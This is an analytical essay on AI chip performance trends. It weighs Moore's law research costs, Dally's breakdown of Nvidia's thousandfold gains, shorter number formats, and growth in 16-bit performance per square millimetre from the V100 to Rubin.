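Sustaining Moore's law has taken a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat the rate of progress as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They find that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, says research productivity for semiconductors falls by 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the industry needs twice as many researchers every ten years to maintain the same pace.

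The blog Nintil describes this result as the United States spending more to get the same yearly progress, so it is evidence of rising costs but not of a slowdown. Progress would slow only if research effort stopped growing fast enough, which Todd worries about.

Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, or by a factor of 18 in a little over 40 years, during which density would have doubled about 20 times. By this rough estimate, each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If density now grows by 1.25x a year, it doubles about every three years, and research effort has to grow by about 4.5 per cent a year to maintain that rate.

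If research effort stopped growing altogether, each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the last, and after ten years density would be growing by about 1.17x a year instead of 1.25x. With a small contribution from design, performance per unit of area would still grow at close to Dean's 1.2x a year. Todd's more pessimistic outcome would require research to get harder much faster than it has since the 1970s. This could happen as transistors approach physical limits, and we couldn't predict it from an average over several decades. A flat budget would also buy less research each year if salaries and equipment became more expensive.

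So far, spending on AI chips shows no sign of levelling off. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Its research and development spending is also growing quickly. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, a compilation of figures from its accounts, lists $8.7 billion, $12.9 billion and $18.5 billion for the financial years ending in January 2024, 2025 and 2026. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier.

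Revenue has grown even faster, so research spending fell from 14 per cent of revenue in the 2024 financial year to 7 per cent in that quarter. Nvidia could therefore increase its research budget for several years after its sales stopped growing, which makes flat chip spending less likely to lead to flat research spending.

These budgets don't pay directly for smaller transistors, though, because Nvidia designs chips, network equipment and software and leaves manufacturing to others. TSMC and the companies that make its machines do most of the research that increases density, and phone makers help pay for it as well as AI companies. Nvidia's spending is therefore better evidence about the 1.1x from design than about the 1.25x from density.

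Nvidia's 2026 annual review states that "Moore's Law slowed", although Nvidia has a reason to emphasize this because it sells specialised processors as the alternative to general-purpose ones.

### If AI does the research

Bloom and colleagues measured the work of human researchers. If AI systems took over much of that work, effective research effort could grow much faster than 4.5 per cent a year. In the simple relationship above, doubling the effort would double the pace of progress, so density would double every year and a half instead of every three years.

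Dean's forecast allows for far less than this. The increase from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's performance density in 2027 is only 9 per cent, because Dean expects AI companies to use most of their automated researchers for other things. Most of the increase comes from chips specialised for inference (running finished models), not from faster progress in transistors.

Even that small gain is uncertain. Inference speed often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory, which is why Dean switches from peak performance to memory bandwidth when estimating how many AI researchers a company could run. A designer who gives more area to fast memory has less left for arithmetic. Specialised inference chips are arriving (Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX was in full production by August 2026), but they could run inference very well without raising peak operations per square millimetre.

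A small effect by 2027 would not rule out a large one later. A data-centre GPU takes several years to develop, so most of the benefit of design work automated in 2026 or 2027 would appear in chips sold around the end of the decade. New manufacturing processes would probably take longer still, because engineers have to make and measure test wafers. An AI system that proposes better experiments doesn't make each wafer move through the factory much faster.

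Any early effect of AI is therefore more likely to be on design. If AI doubled the pace of design improvements, from 1.1x to 1.21x a year, performance per unit of area could keep growing by 1.35x a year even if density grew by only 1.12x. But as Fuchs and Wentzlaff pointed out, there may be only so many good ways to multiply matrices with a given number of transistors. If so, faster research would also use them up sooner.

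## The view that chip design and smaller number formats can beat the trend

The best reason to expect more from chip design is how much Nvidia has already gained from it. At the Computex trade fair in 2024, the company compared its 2016 P100 GPU, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. This is roughly a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 2.4x a year. Three more years at that rate would make a chip about 14 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times at 1.35x a year.

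This trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt (2023) credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name and reports that Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, expects the trend to continue even as Moore's law fades.

### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally (2023) divided a similar gain into its parts in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference. He started with the K20X of 2012, which performs 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second, and ended with the H100, which performs about 4,000 trillion FP8 operations per second with sparsity.

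| Source of the gain | Over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 1.32x |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5x | 1.29x |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5x | 1.10x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 1.07x |
| All together | 1,000x | 2.00x |

Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Blackwell and got a 5,000x gain in 12 years. He attributed 32x to number formats, 3x to the process, 2x to sparsity and 2x to putting two dies in one package. He gave no figure for instructions, but they would have to contribute about 13x to make up the total. Dally conceded that the gain is "really 2,500", because Blackwell has two dies.

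These factors describe whole chips, so they need adjusting for a comparison per square millimetre. The ten-year list has no entry for chip size, although chips grew. The K20X belongs to Nvidia's Kepler generation, whose large dies measured about 561 square millimetres (half the K80's total silicon area). The H100 has about 1.45 times that area, and the increase must be included in one of the other factors.

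Dally's factor for the process is also lower than it would be in a per-area comparison, because he measures it by performance per watt. He says the spacing of the metal wires on a chip shrank by a little less than 3x between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre processes. If everything shrank that much in both directions, almost nine times as many transistors would fit on the same area, an increase of about 1.2x a year. Some of the gain that Dally credits to design therefore depended on having more transistors.

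Users rarely get the factor of 2 for sparsity in practice. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, say that nobody used the feature because it meant retraining the model. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, also blame the loss of accuracy, especially in short formats. They add that AMD dropped this kind of sparsity for the shortest formats on its MI355X to save silicon area.

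### Why shorter numbers save area

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 64 of these one-bit products and multiplying two 4-bit integers takes 16, so halving the number of bits cuts the number of products to a quarter.

A floating-point multiplier multiplies only the significant digits and adds the exponents, and addition takes much less circuitry than multiplication. The area saved by switching to a smaller format therefore depends on how many significant bits each format has, counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store.

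| Format | Significant bits | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (the version with three stored fraction bits) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

By this count, an FP32 multiplier should be 4.8 times as large as an FP16 one. Dally lists their areas as 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometres on a 45-nanometre process, a ratio of 4.7.

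Other parts of the chip shrink less. An adder's area is roughly proportional to the number of bits, and so is the amount of data that wires carry and registers hold. Tensor cores add up products in a longer format than the inputs, so that rounding errors don't accumulate. The first tensor cores multiplied FP16 numbers but could keep the sum in FP32. In Dally's list, an FP32 adder takes 4,184 square micrometres, 15 times as much as an 8-bit integer multiplier. Tensor cores can share some of this circuitry between many products, but once the multipliers are this small, shrinking them further frees little space.

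This is probably why halving the number of bits usually only doubles the peak throughput on a specification sheet, as it does on the H100. Dally counts a fourfold energy saving for each of the steps from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to eight, and "almost 4x" for the step to four. But the first two steps already multiply to 16x, so his total of 32x leaves only 2x for the last.

The share of Nvidia's gain that came from number formats depends on whether halving the length of a number is worth 4x or 2x. Without sparsity and the larger die, the thousandfold gain up to the H100 is about 345x per square millimetre. Going from FP32 to FP8 takes two halvings. If each was worth 4x, all other improvements together contributed about 22x (1.36x a year). If each was worth 2x, they contributed 86x (1.56x a year). Either way, these other improvements alone at least matched Dean's 1.35x a year over that decade.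 Much of this came from better instructions, though, and there is little left to gain from those.

### One instruction for many operations

Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates that this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a 45-nanometre process. The arithmetic in a 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so these preparatory steps use almost all the energy.

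Nvidia's solution was to make each instruction do more. The table uses Dally's energy figures and, for the number of operations, his 2026 talk.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 | 83% |
| Matrix multiplication on the first tensor cores | 128 | 110 | 21% |

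Total energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, close to the 12.5x in Dally's breakdown. The chip also uses its area more efficiently, because the circuits that fetch and decode instructions now serve many more multipliers.

In 2026 Dally put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11 per cent. Even if Nvidia could eliminate it, its GPUs could do only 1.12 times as much arithmetic with the same energy. Wider instructions, which gave a 12.5x improvement in the past decade, can therefore add very little in the next one. Some other design idea may provide a similar gain, as Nesov would point out.

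### Measuring progress in one format

Number formats and tensor cores already had a large effect in 2023. Epoch AI found that, compared with their own FP32 speed, AI chips were on average about 5x as fast with TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format for tensor cores), 8x as fast with 16-bit tensor operations and 13x as fast with 8-bit integers. At the historical growth rate, gains of this size would have taken up to nine years. Epoch AI cautioned that using fewer bits explained only part of the gains, since the chips also had matrix instructions, data compression and better routes for moving data.

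Del Sozzo and colleagues include such gains in a growth rate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 without comparing one format with another. Their 16-bit series uses the FP32 peak for GPUs from before 2016, which had no circuits for FP16 and handled it in software at FP32 speed. It uses the FP16 peak of the ordinary cores from the Pascal generation of 2016, and that of the tensor cores from Volta in 2017. Epoch AI keeps ordinary and tensor cores in separate trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining them because both take up space on the chip, so a designer can remove one kind to make room for the other.

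Besides the 1.62x a year for all 102 GPUs, they find that 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 1.69 a year when they count only the best GPU of each year. Epoch AI's later estimate for 16-bit performance was 1.36x a year. The gap comes partly from the separate trends and partly from Epoch AI's wider range of chips, many of which few AI developers use.

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law, which amounts to growth of 138 per cent a year. That is nearly double the highest rate they found, 73 per cent for 16-bit operations with sparsity. The Computex comparison uses only five GPUs or GPU families and takes each one's peak in the shortest format it supports, so it moves from 16 bits to four. They consider the comparison questionable even as a description of past growth, and wrong as a basis for prediction because the number of bits can't keep falling.

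Their own series also contains a large jump, since FP16 circuits and tensor cores together raised performance roughly tenfold. They defend it because the early chips really did run 16-bit calculations at FP32 speed. Spread over 18 years, the jump amounts to 1.14x a year, so growth among the top GPUs would have been about 1.48x a year without it. Dividing by the 1.07x annual growth in area that Epoch AI found for the average die gives about 1.39x per unit of area. The series also counts a package with two dies as one GPU, so accounting for the two-die packages at the end would probably lower the figure further. This correction is rough, and Nesov's warning about subtracting "one-time" gains applies to it. But it suggests that the high rate per chip is compatible with about 1.35x a year per square millimetre once the largest jump and the growth in area are removed.

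Designers also made room for tensor cores by giving up other capabilities, such as performance in FP64, a 64-bit format that scientific simulations often need. Nvidia's FP64 performance peaked with the H100. By 2025 AMD's MI355X was 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's B300, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the B300, an updated Blackwell chip, is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

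### What changed in Rubin

Rubin takes the move towards short formats further. Chu and colleagues divide its gain in dense FP4 performance over the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems into three factors. The number of streaming multiprocessors (the blocks that contain the cores) rises from 160 to 224, each one's tensor cores do twice as much work per clock cycle, and the clock speed increases from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz:

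1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

Each streaming multiprocessor can now do 32,768 FP4 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, which gives the peak on the specification sheet:

224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion ≈ 35,000 trillion operations per second

The wider tensor cores take in more numbers at a time along the dimension over which they add up products. In an example from NVIDIA, Blackwell needs four passes for a multiplication that Rubin does in two.

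In Rubin, Nvidia widened the tensor cores for FP8 and FP4 only. In BF16, each core does as much per cycle as one of Blackwell's. Tom's Hardware lists a 16-bit peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second, well short of the 6,000 trillion that Dean projected. This official rating is about 1.6 times Blackwell's, slightly below the 1.75 times that more cores and a faster clock would suggest. Rubin also has 60 per cent more transistors than Blackwell, so its 16-bit performance grew no more than its transistor count, while its FP4 performance grew about twice as much. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet that most training and inference will move to FP8 and FP4.

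Rubin also supports weights of about three bits. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares one 64-bit table, so the total is 3.125 bits per weight. Nvidia's main FP4 format, NVFP4, needs 4.5 bits per number because every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor.

Ibarra and colleagues explain that the values in the table can be spaced in any way, so a developer can place them where most of a model's weights are. They estimate that the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 1,094 gigabytes, roughly 390 gigabytes less than in a common 4-bit format. It is unclear whether accuracy would be better or worse, since NVFP4 can adapt to much smaller groups of weights.

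But the tensor core looks up each value and then multiplies in FP8. The new format saves memory and the time spent reading it, which can make a chatbot respond faster, but it doesn't increase operations per square millimetre. On a calculation limited by arithmetic, it would be slower than FP4, which runs at twice the FP8 rate.

The other new feature is sparsity in activations, the intermediate results that a model computes as it runs. Rubin can keep two of every four values, set the others to zero and do the next multiplication at twice the speed, and the model doesn't need retraining. Nvidia proposes using this in attention, the part of a model that weighs earlier pieces of text by their relevance to the current one. Nvidia calls the method "simple, safe, and effective" but has published no accuracy data, and Ibarra and colleagues doubt that a model can lose half of its attention scores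 without becoming less accurate.

Nvidia's advertised FP4 peak of 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference relies on sparsity. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues understood this feature to skip only values that were already zero. That would preserve accuracy, but the speed-up would depend on how many values were zero. In July, Ibarra and colleagues described it as discarding half the values in each group. Either way, the dense figure of 35,000 trillion is safer to use for a trend.

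### Below four bits

Going from FP32 to FP4 took three halvings between 2012 and 2024. If each doubled performance, they contributed 1.19x a year. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, and at the same pace they would take eight years. A continued 1.19x a year from smaller formats, combined with Dean's long-run estimate of 1.2x a year in a fixed format, would make performance per unit of area grow by about 1.43x a year. If models could work with such short numbers, growth might stay above 1.35x until the early 2030s.

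There are good reasons to doubt this view. A 2-bit number can take only four values and a 1-bit number only two. An FP4 multiplication already needs only four one-bit products, so most of the circuit's area must be in adders and other parts that don't shrink as quickly. Rubin's 3-bit weights also show that a shorter format doesn't always make the arithmetic faster.

Dally is more optimistic. He says chips can use well under four bits per value, and that arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a value in less than one bit on average. That would save memory, but a chip would presumably have to decode the values before multiplying them. He accepts that the easy steps are over and that the step after FP4 will be harder, but he still sees room for "a bunch of doublings".

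Dally's argument is strongest on getting more accuracy from the same number of bits. Most values in a neural network are close to zero, with a few far away. If a 4-bit format covers the whole range, its 16 values are too far apart near zero, where most of the numbers are. Cutting off the extremes increases the error on those few numbers but lets the format represent the rest more precisely. Dally says that the best cut-off makes four bits almost as accurate as six, and that giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor adds roughly another bit of accuracy. Nvidia uses both methods in NVFP4.

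Chips can also store the logarithm of each number. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their logarithms, and the largest rounding error in a 4-bit format is 9 per cent instead of 13. Adding numbers becomes harder, but a chip can postpone most of the extra work until it has combined thousands of them. Dally admits that logarithmic formats haven't had much commercial success because floating point is almost as good.

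### Training in short formats

Short formats are easier to use for inference than for training. An experimental Nvidia chip that Dally described in 2023 ran BERT, a language model from 2018, in a 4-bit format with negligible loss of accuracy. For inference, a developer can adjust the finished weights to suit the format. Training changes the weights by small amounts over many steps. If the format is too coarse, rounding can erase these changes or push them in the wrong direction.

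Tom's Hardware lists Rubin's 35,000 trillion operations per second under "NVFP4 Training". That is a speed rating and doesn't show whether a model trained in FP4 would be as good as one trained in a longer format.

Developers can also mix formats and keep the most sensitive calculations in BF16, but this gets more expensive as the gap between formats widens. If a tenth of the operations stay in BF16 and the rest run in FP4, Rubin's average peak falls from 35,000 to about 20,000 trillion operations per second:

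1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 35,000 + 0.1 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 19,700

Blackwell's peaks are 10,000 and 2,500 trillion, so the same mix gives about 7,700 trillion. Rubin's advantage is then 2.6x instead of 3.5x, and only 1.6x for a developer who trains entirely in BF16. Shorter formats can therefore beat the trend in training only if nearly all of the calculation moves to them.

### Chips built only for inference

A chip that doesn't have to train models can leave out more. Dally warns against leaving out too much, because AI developers keep changing their models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, handled attention in a new way, and a chip with the older method built into its circuits couldn't have taken advantage of it.

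Inference has two stages that place very different demands on the chip. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When serving a single user, the chip has to read all the weights involved for every token but uses each weight only once per read, so memory speed is usually the limit.

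Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, report that Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill, has a dense FP4 peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second on one large die. Rubin's final rating works out to 17,500 per die, so the CPX would have been about 1.14 times as fast on a similar area. They think Nvidia achieved this by cutting back circuits for longer number formats. They doubt that the chip could sustain close to its peak at its estimated 800 watts.

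The Groq 3, which Nvidia obtained through a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, is designed for decode. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes a die close to the reticle limit, with 500 megabytes of fast on-chip memory taking up much of its area. Nvidia lists this memory at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times the speed of Rubin's memory stacks. Only a small part of the die is for multiplying matrices, and its FP8 peak is about 1,200 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the 2022 H100, which has a die of about the same size.

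Groq 3 can still be a good use of silicon. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), which covers Nvidia's presentation at Hot Chips, reports that adding these chips to Rubin GPUs raises output by up to five times at the fastest speeds per user. But total output per watt falls as more work moves to them, and GPUs remain better when users can wait. Samsung makes the chip, which needs no high-bandwidth memory, so Nvidia can produce it without using scarce capacity at TSMC.

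Nvidia left the CPX out of its line-up at its GTC conference in March 2026, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* reports that the chip may return with the Feynman generation in 2028. For now, the inference-only chip Nvidia is producing does less arithmetic per square millimetre than its GPUs.

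## What five generations of Nvidia GPUs show

Nvidia's specifications are enough to calculate growth in performance per square millimetre without converting a per-chip trend or relying on rumours about future products. The V100 of 2017 is a sensible starting point because it was the first Nvidia GPU with tensor cores, and starting earlier would count their introduction as growth. Four generations of large data-centre GPUs have followed it: the A100, H100, B200 and Rubin.

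From the V100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit performance per unit of area rose about 16-fold, or 1.36x a year, almost exactly the rate Dean assumed. But growth has slowed, from an average of 1.50x a year up to the H100 to 1.20x a year since.

### The specifications

All the peaks in this table are dense and in trillions of operations per second. "Est." marks an estimate.

| GPU | Shipping date | Die area (mm²) | FP32, ordinary cores | 16-bit, tensor cores | FP8 | FP4 |
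|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Third quarter of 2017 | 815 | 15.7 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | May 2020 | 826 | 19.5 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | September 2022 | 814 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 | Late 2024 (est.) | 1,600 (est.) | 63–78 (est.) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Rubin, compute dies only | Second half of 2026 | 1,600 (est.) | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Rubin, with input-output chiplets | Second half of 2026 | 1,920–2,080 (est.) | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

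Official speed figures for the same chip can differ. For the H100, NVIDIA's white paper (2022) gives preliminary peaks of 1,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 60 trillion in FP32. The final figures, which Lockwood lists in an online hardware reference, are 989 trillion and 67 trillion. For the V100, the table uses the faster of two versions. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the version on a plug-in card reached 112 trillion instead of 125 trillion.

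The peak figures for Rubin are the dense ones on NVIDIA's product page. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the FP4 peak without sparsity as 25,000 trillion operations per second, which is half the sparse peak. Dense peaks are half the sparse peak on most earlier chips, but 25,000 trillion is almost 30 per cent below Rubin's dense figure.

The B200's FP32 speed is uncertain. Epoch AI's data imply about 63 trillion operations per second. But the chip has 160 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and if each has 128 FP32 cores, as in the H100, a clock speed of 1.90 gigahertz gives about 78 trillion. The same calculation for Rubin gives 136 trillion, close to the official figure of 130 trillion, so the higher figure for the B200 may well be right. Either way, the B200's FP32 performance per square millimetre is far below the H100's.

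Nvidia published the areas of its three single-die chips, but Wccftech's comparison table still lists the B200's area as "TBD". Nvidia describes Rubin's two compute dies as "reticle limited", and HWCooling puts each at around 800 square millimetres, or about 1,600 in total. Chu and colleagues write that Rubin keeps Blackwell's basic structure of two reticle-sized dies, so 1,600 is a reasonable estimate for the B200 too. The true areas are probably within 5 per cent of this, since a die can't be much larger than 800 square millimetres and the earlier chips were all between 814 and 826.

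Rubin also has two smaller chiplets for input and output, which connect it to other GPUs and to the main processor. On earlier GPUs these circuits were on the main dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (*NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025) estimated that moving them out could free 20 to 30 per cent of the area for computation. If the chiplets are as large as the space they free, they add between 320 and 480 square millimetres. This is a rough guess, because HWCooling thinks Nvidia probably makes the chiplets on an older process, where the same circuits could take up more room.

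The shipping dates are approximate too. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla V100 with Volta GPU at GTC 2017* (2017) reported that the V100 would ship in the third quarter of that year, and the growth rates below use mid-August. For the A100 they use the launch date, and for the H100 they use Epoch AI's date of September 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B200 as a 2024 release, and the month used here, December, is an assumption. Nvidia planned to start shipping Rubin in the second half of 2026, and the rates use September, the middle of that period.

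### Growth from chip to chip

The V100 performs 0.153 trillion 16-bit operations per second per square millimetre and Rubin performs 2.5 trillion. The two dates are 9.08 years apart:

(2.5 ÷ 0.153)^(1 ÷ 9.08) ≈ 1.36

The next table does the same for each step and splits the gain into three factors, which multiply to give the total. A GPU's 16-bit peak depends on its number of SMs, the operations each SM does per clock cycle and the clock speed. The last column is the total gain divided by the other two factors, so it also includes any rounding in the official peaks.

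| Step | 16-bit gain per mm² | Per year | SMs per mm² | Work per SM per cycle | Clock speed (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.46x | 1.39x | 1.33x | 2x | 0.92x |
| A100 to H100 | 3.22x | 1.65x | 1.24x | 2x | 1.30x |
| H100 to B200 | 1.29x | 1.12x | 0.62x | 2x | 1.04x |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.60x | 1.31x | 1.40x | 1x | 1.14x |

Nvidia made the V100 on a 12-nanometre process and the A100 on a 7-nanometre process. The A100 had 108 working SMs, up from 80, on nearly the same area. According to NVIDIA (2020), each A100 SM did 1,024 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per cycle, twice as many as a V100 SM. The peak performance figures imply that the A100's clock was about 8 per cent slower, which reduced the gain.

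With the H100, Nvidia doubled the work per SM again, and it credits the move to TSMC's 4N process with making room for more SMs and allowing a higher clock speed. The higher clock speed contributed about 1.3x, and without it the gain would have been 2.48x, almost the same as in the previous generation. Higher clock speeds usually need more power per square millimetre, so this part of the gain is harder to repeat than it looks.

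With the B200, Nvidia doubled the 16-bit work per SM for the third time. The manufacturing process hardly changed, so the wider tensor cores used transistors that could otherwise have gone to more SMs. Each B200 die has 80 working SMs, compared with 132 on the H100, which is 38 per cent fewer per unit area. The net gain in performance per unit area was therefore only 1.23x, and a slightly faster clock brought it to 1.29x.

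Rubin had a new process and 40 per cent more SMs, but Nvidia left the 16-bit work per SM unchanged. Doubling it a fourth time would have given Rubin a 16-bit peak of about 8,000 trillion operations per second if the number of SMs and the clock had stayed the same. Judging by the B200, however, Nvidia would have had to give up many of those SMs, so the peak would probably have been well below 8,000.

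Because the B200 was a second design on the same class of process as the H100, one can also treat Rubin as the H100's direct successor. That leaves three changes of process, with gains of 2.46x over 2.75 years, 3.22x over 2.33 years and 2.06x over 4 years. The last gain is the smallest, but the longer wait lowered the yearly rate more than the smaller gain did. If Rubin had arrived two and a half years after the H100, the same 2.06x would have been 1.33x a year, close to the trend.

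This is a reason to take the slowdown seriously, since Nvidia can't easily shorten the time between TSMC's processes, but it is only one observation. Nvidia also chose to use Rubin's new transistors mostly for shorter number formats, so the slow growth in 16-bit performance partly reflects its judgment about what AI developers want.

### The same chips in other formats

Growth over the four years since the H100 is very different when measured in another number format. In this table, "highest peak" means the fastest dense floating-point rate each chip supports: 16-bit on the V100, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin.

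| Measure per mm² | H100 to Rubin, per year | V100 to Rubin, per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 1.00x | 1.17x |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 1.20x | 1.36x |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1.46x | – |
| Highest peak | 1.73x | 1.73x |
| Performance density (export rule) | 1.46x | 1.48x |

FP32 performance per square millimetre on ordinary cores more than tripled between the A100 and the H100, largely because Nvidia doubled the number of FP32 cores in each SM from 64 to 128. It then fell by at least 40 per cent with the B200, and Rubin has only returned it to the H100's level. Forecasts that extended Epoch AI's original trend in FP32 performance per unit of area would have been wrong from 2022 on.

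FP8 performance per square millimetre has grown faster than 1.35x a year, but nearly all of that growth came in one step. It grew 1.12x a year from the H100 to the B200, the same as 16-bit performance, and then 3.5-fold from the B200 to Rubin in less than two years, or about 2.05x a year. Three chips and one large jump are not enough to establish a trend. A forecaster looking at FP8 in early 2025 would have seen slow growth and had no reason to expect the jump.

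Only two of the chips support FP4, and performance per square millimetre also grew 2.05x a year between them. Including 4-bit integers (INT4) extends the series back to 2020, when the A100 could do 1,248 trillion dense INT4 operations per second, although Nvidia dropped the format from the H100. From the A100's INT4 to Rubin's FP4, performance per square millimetre grew about 1.53x a year. This probably understates the improvement, because FP4 covers a wider range of values than INT4 and is more useful for AI.

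The term "32-bit performance" has been ambiguous since the A100 introduced TF32, a shortened format. From the V100 to Rubin, performance per square millimetre grew 1.58x a year if TF32 counts as 32-bit and 1.17x if it doesn't. This ambiguity explains part of a disagreement between published trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 and find that 32-bit performance per chip grew 1.51x a year, while the Epoch AI figure they compare it with is 1.28x for ordinary FP32.

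Nvidia takes advantage of such ambiguities in its own comparisons. AIwire's *Nvidia Launches Ampere GPU with Up to 20X the AI Performance* (2020) repeats the 20x figure from the A100's launch, which is the A100's sparse TF32 peak (312 trillion operations per second) divided by the V100's ordinary FP32 peak (15.7 trillion). Over the three years between the two chips, that would be growth of 2.7x a year. The A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in dense 16-bit operations and 1.24 times as fast in FP32 on ordinary cores.

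With Rubin, the choice of format matters even for the export rule's TPP (speed times bit length). The B200's TPP is 40,000 in 16-bit, FP8 and FP4 alike, but Rubin's FP8 peak is 4.4 times its 16-bit peak:

16-bit: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000

FP8: 17,500 × 8 = 140,000

FP4: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000

Rubin's performance density is about 87.5 when calculated from the highest value, as the rule requires, compared with 25 for the B200 and 19.4 for the H100. It would be 40 if calculated from the 16-bit figure.

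### Other choices that change the rate

Apart from the number format, the choice of chips affects the growth rate most. This table gives the yearly growth in 16-bit performance per square millimetre for every pair of chips.

| From | To A100 | To H100 | To B200 | To Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.39x | 1.50x | 1.37x | 1.36x |
| A100 | – | 1.65x | 1.36x | 1.35x |
| H100 | – | – | 1.12x | 1.20x |
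| B200 | – | – | – | 1.31x |

The H100 was an unusually large improvement, so growth looks fast over any period that ends with it and slow over any period that starts with it. This is a problem for forecasts, which usually use the H100 as the reference chip. The four periods that start with the V100 or A100 and end with the B200 or Rubin all give growth of between 1.35x and 1.37x per year. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all five values gives 1.36x.

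That agreement is evidence for 1.35x as a long-run average, but the four periods overlap heavily and all include the jump to the H100. Five chips are too few to show whether the H100 was ahead of schedule, in which case the average should continue, or marked the end of a fast period, in which case 1.20x deserves more weight.

Starting one generation earlier, with the P100 of 2016, would raise the long-run average a lot, to roughly 1.5x a year through Rubin. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) lists 21 trillion operations per second for the P100 in its faster mode, and Wccftech gives the chip's area as 610 square millimetres. A year later, the V100 was about 4.5 times as fast per unit of area because of its tensor cores.

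The remaining choices matter less. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | H100 to Rubin, per year | V100 to Rubin, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.20x | 1.36x |
| Announcement dates instead of shipping dates | 1.21x | 1.38x |
| Rubin dated to April 2026 | 1.22x | 1.38x |
| Input-output chiplets included | 1.12x–1.14x | 1.32x–1.33x |
| Every SM on the die counted as working | 1.20x | 1.37x |

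Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, according to insideHPC's *At GTC NVIDIA Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022), six months before the shipping date used here. Using announcement dates, growth from the A100 to the H100 was 1.88x a year instead of 1.65x. The table uses January 2026 as Rubin's announcement date, when Nvidia formally launched it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia had already shown a version of the specifications in March 2025, and counting from then would make growth look even faster.

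Whether to count the chiplets matters most. Leaving them out raises Rubin's performance per unit of area because some circuits have moved off the main dies, even though those circuits still take up silicon. The H100's 814 square millimetres include the same functions, so the rate with chiplets is the fairer comparison of total silicon. The rate without them is still useful for measuring how much computation the most advanced wafers provide, especially if Nvidia makes the chiplets on an older and cheaper process. The export rule would count the chiplets if their transistors are non-planar, which would lower Rubin's performance density from 87.5 to between 67 and 73.

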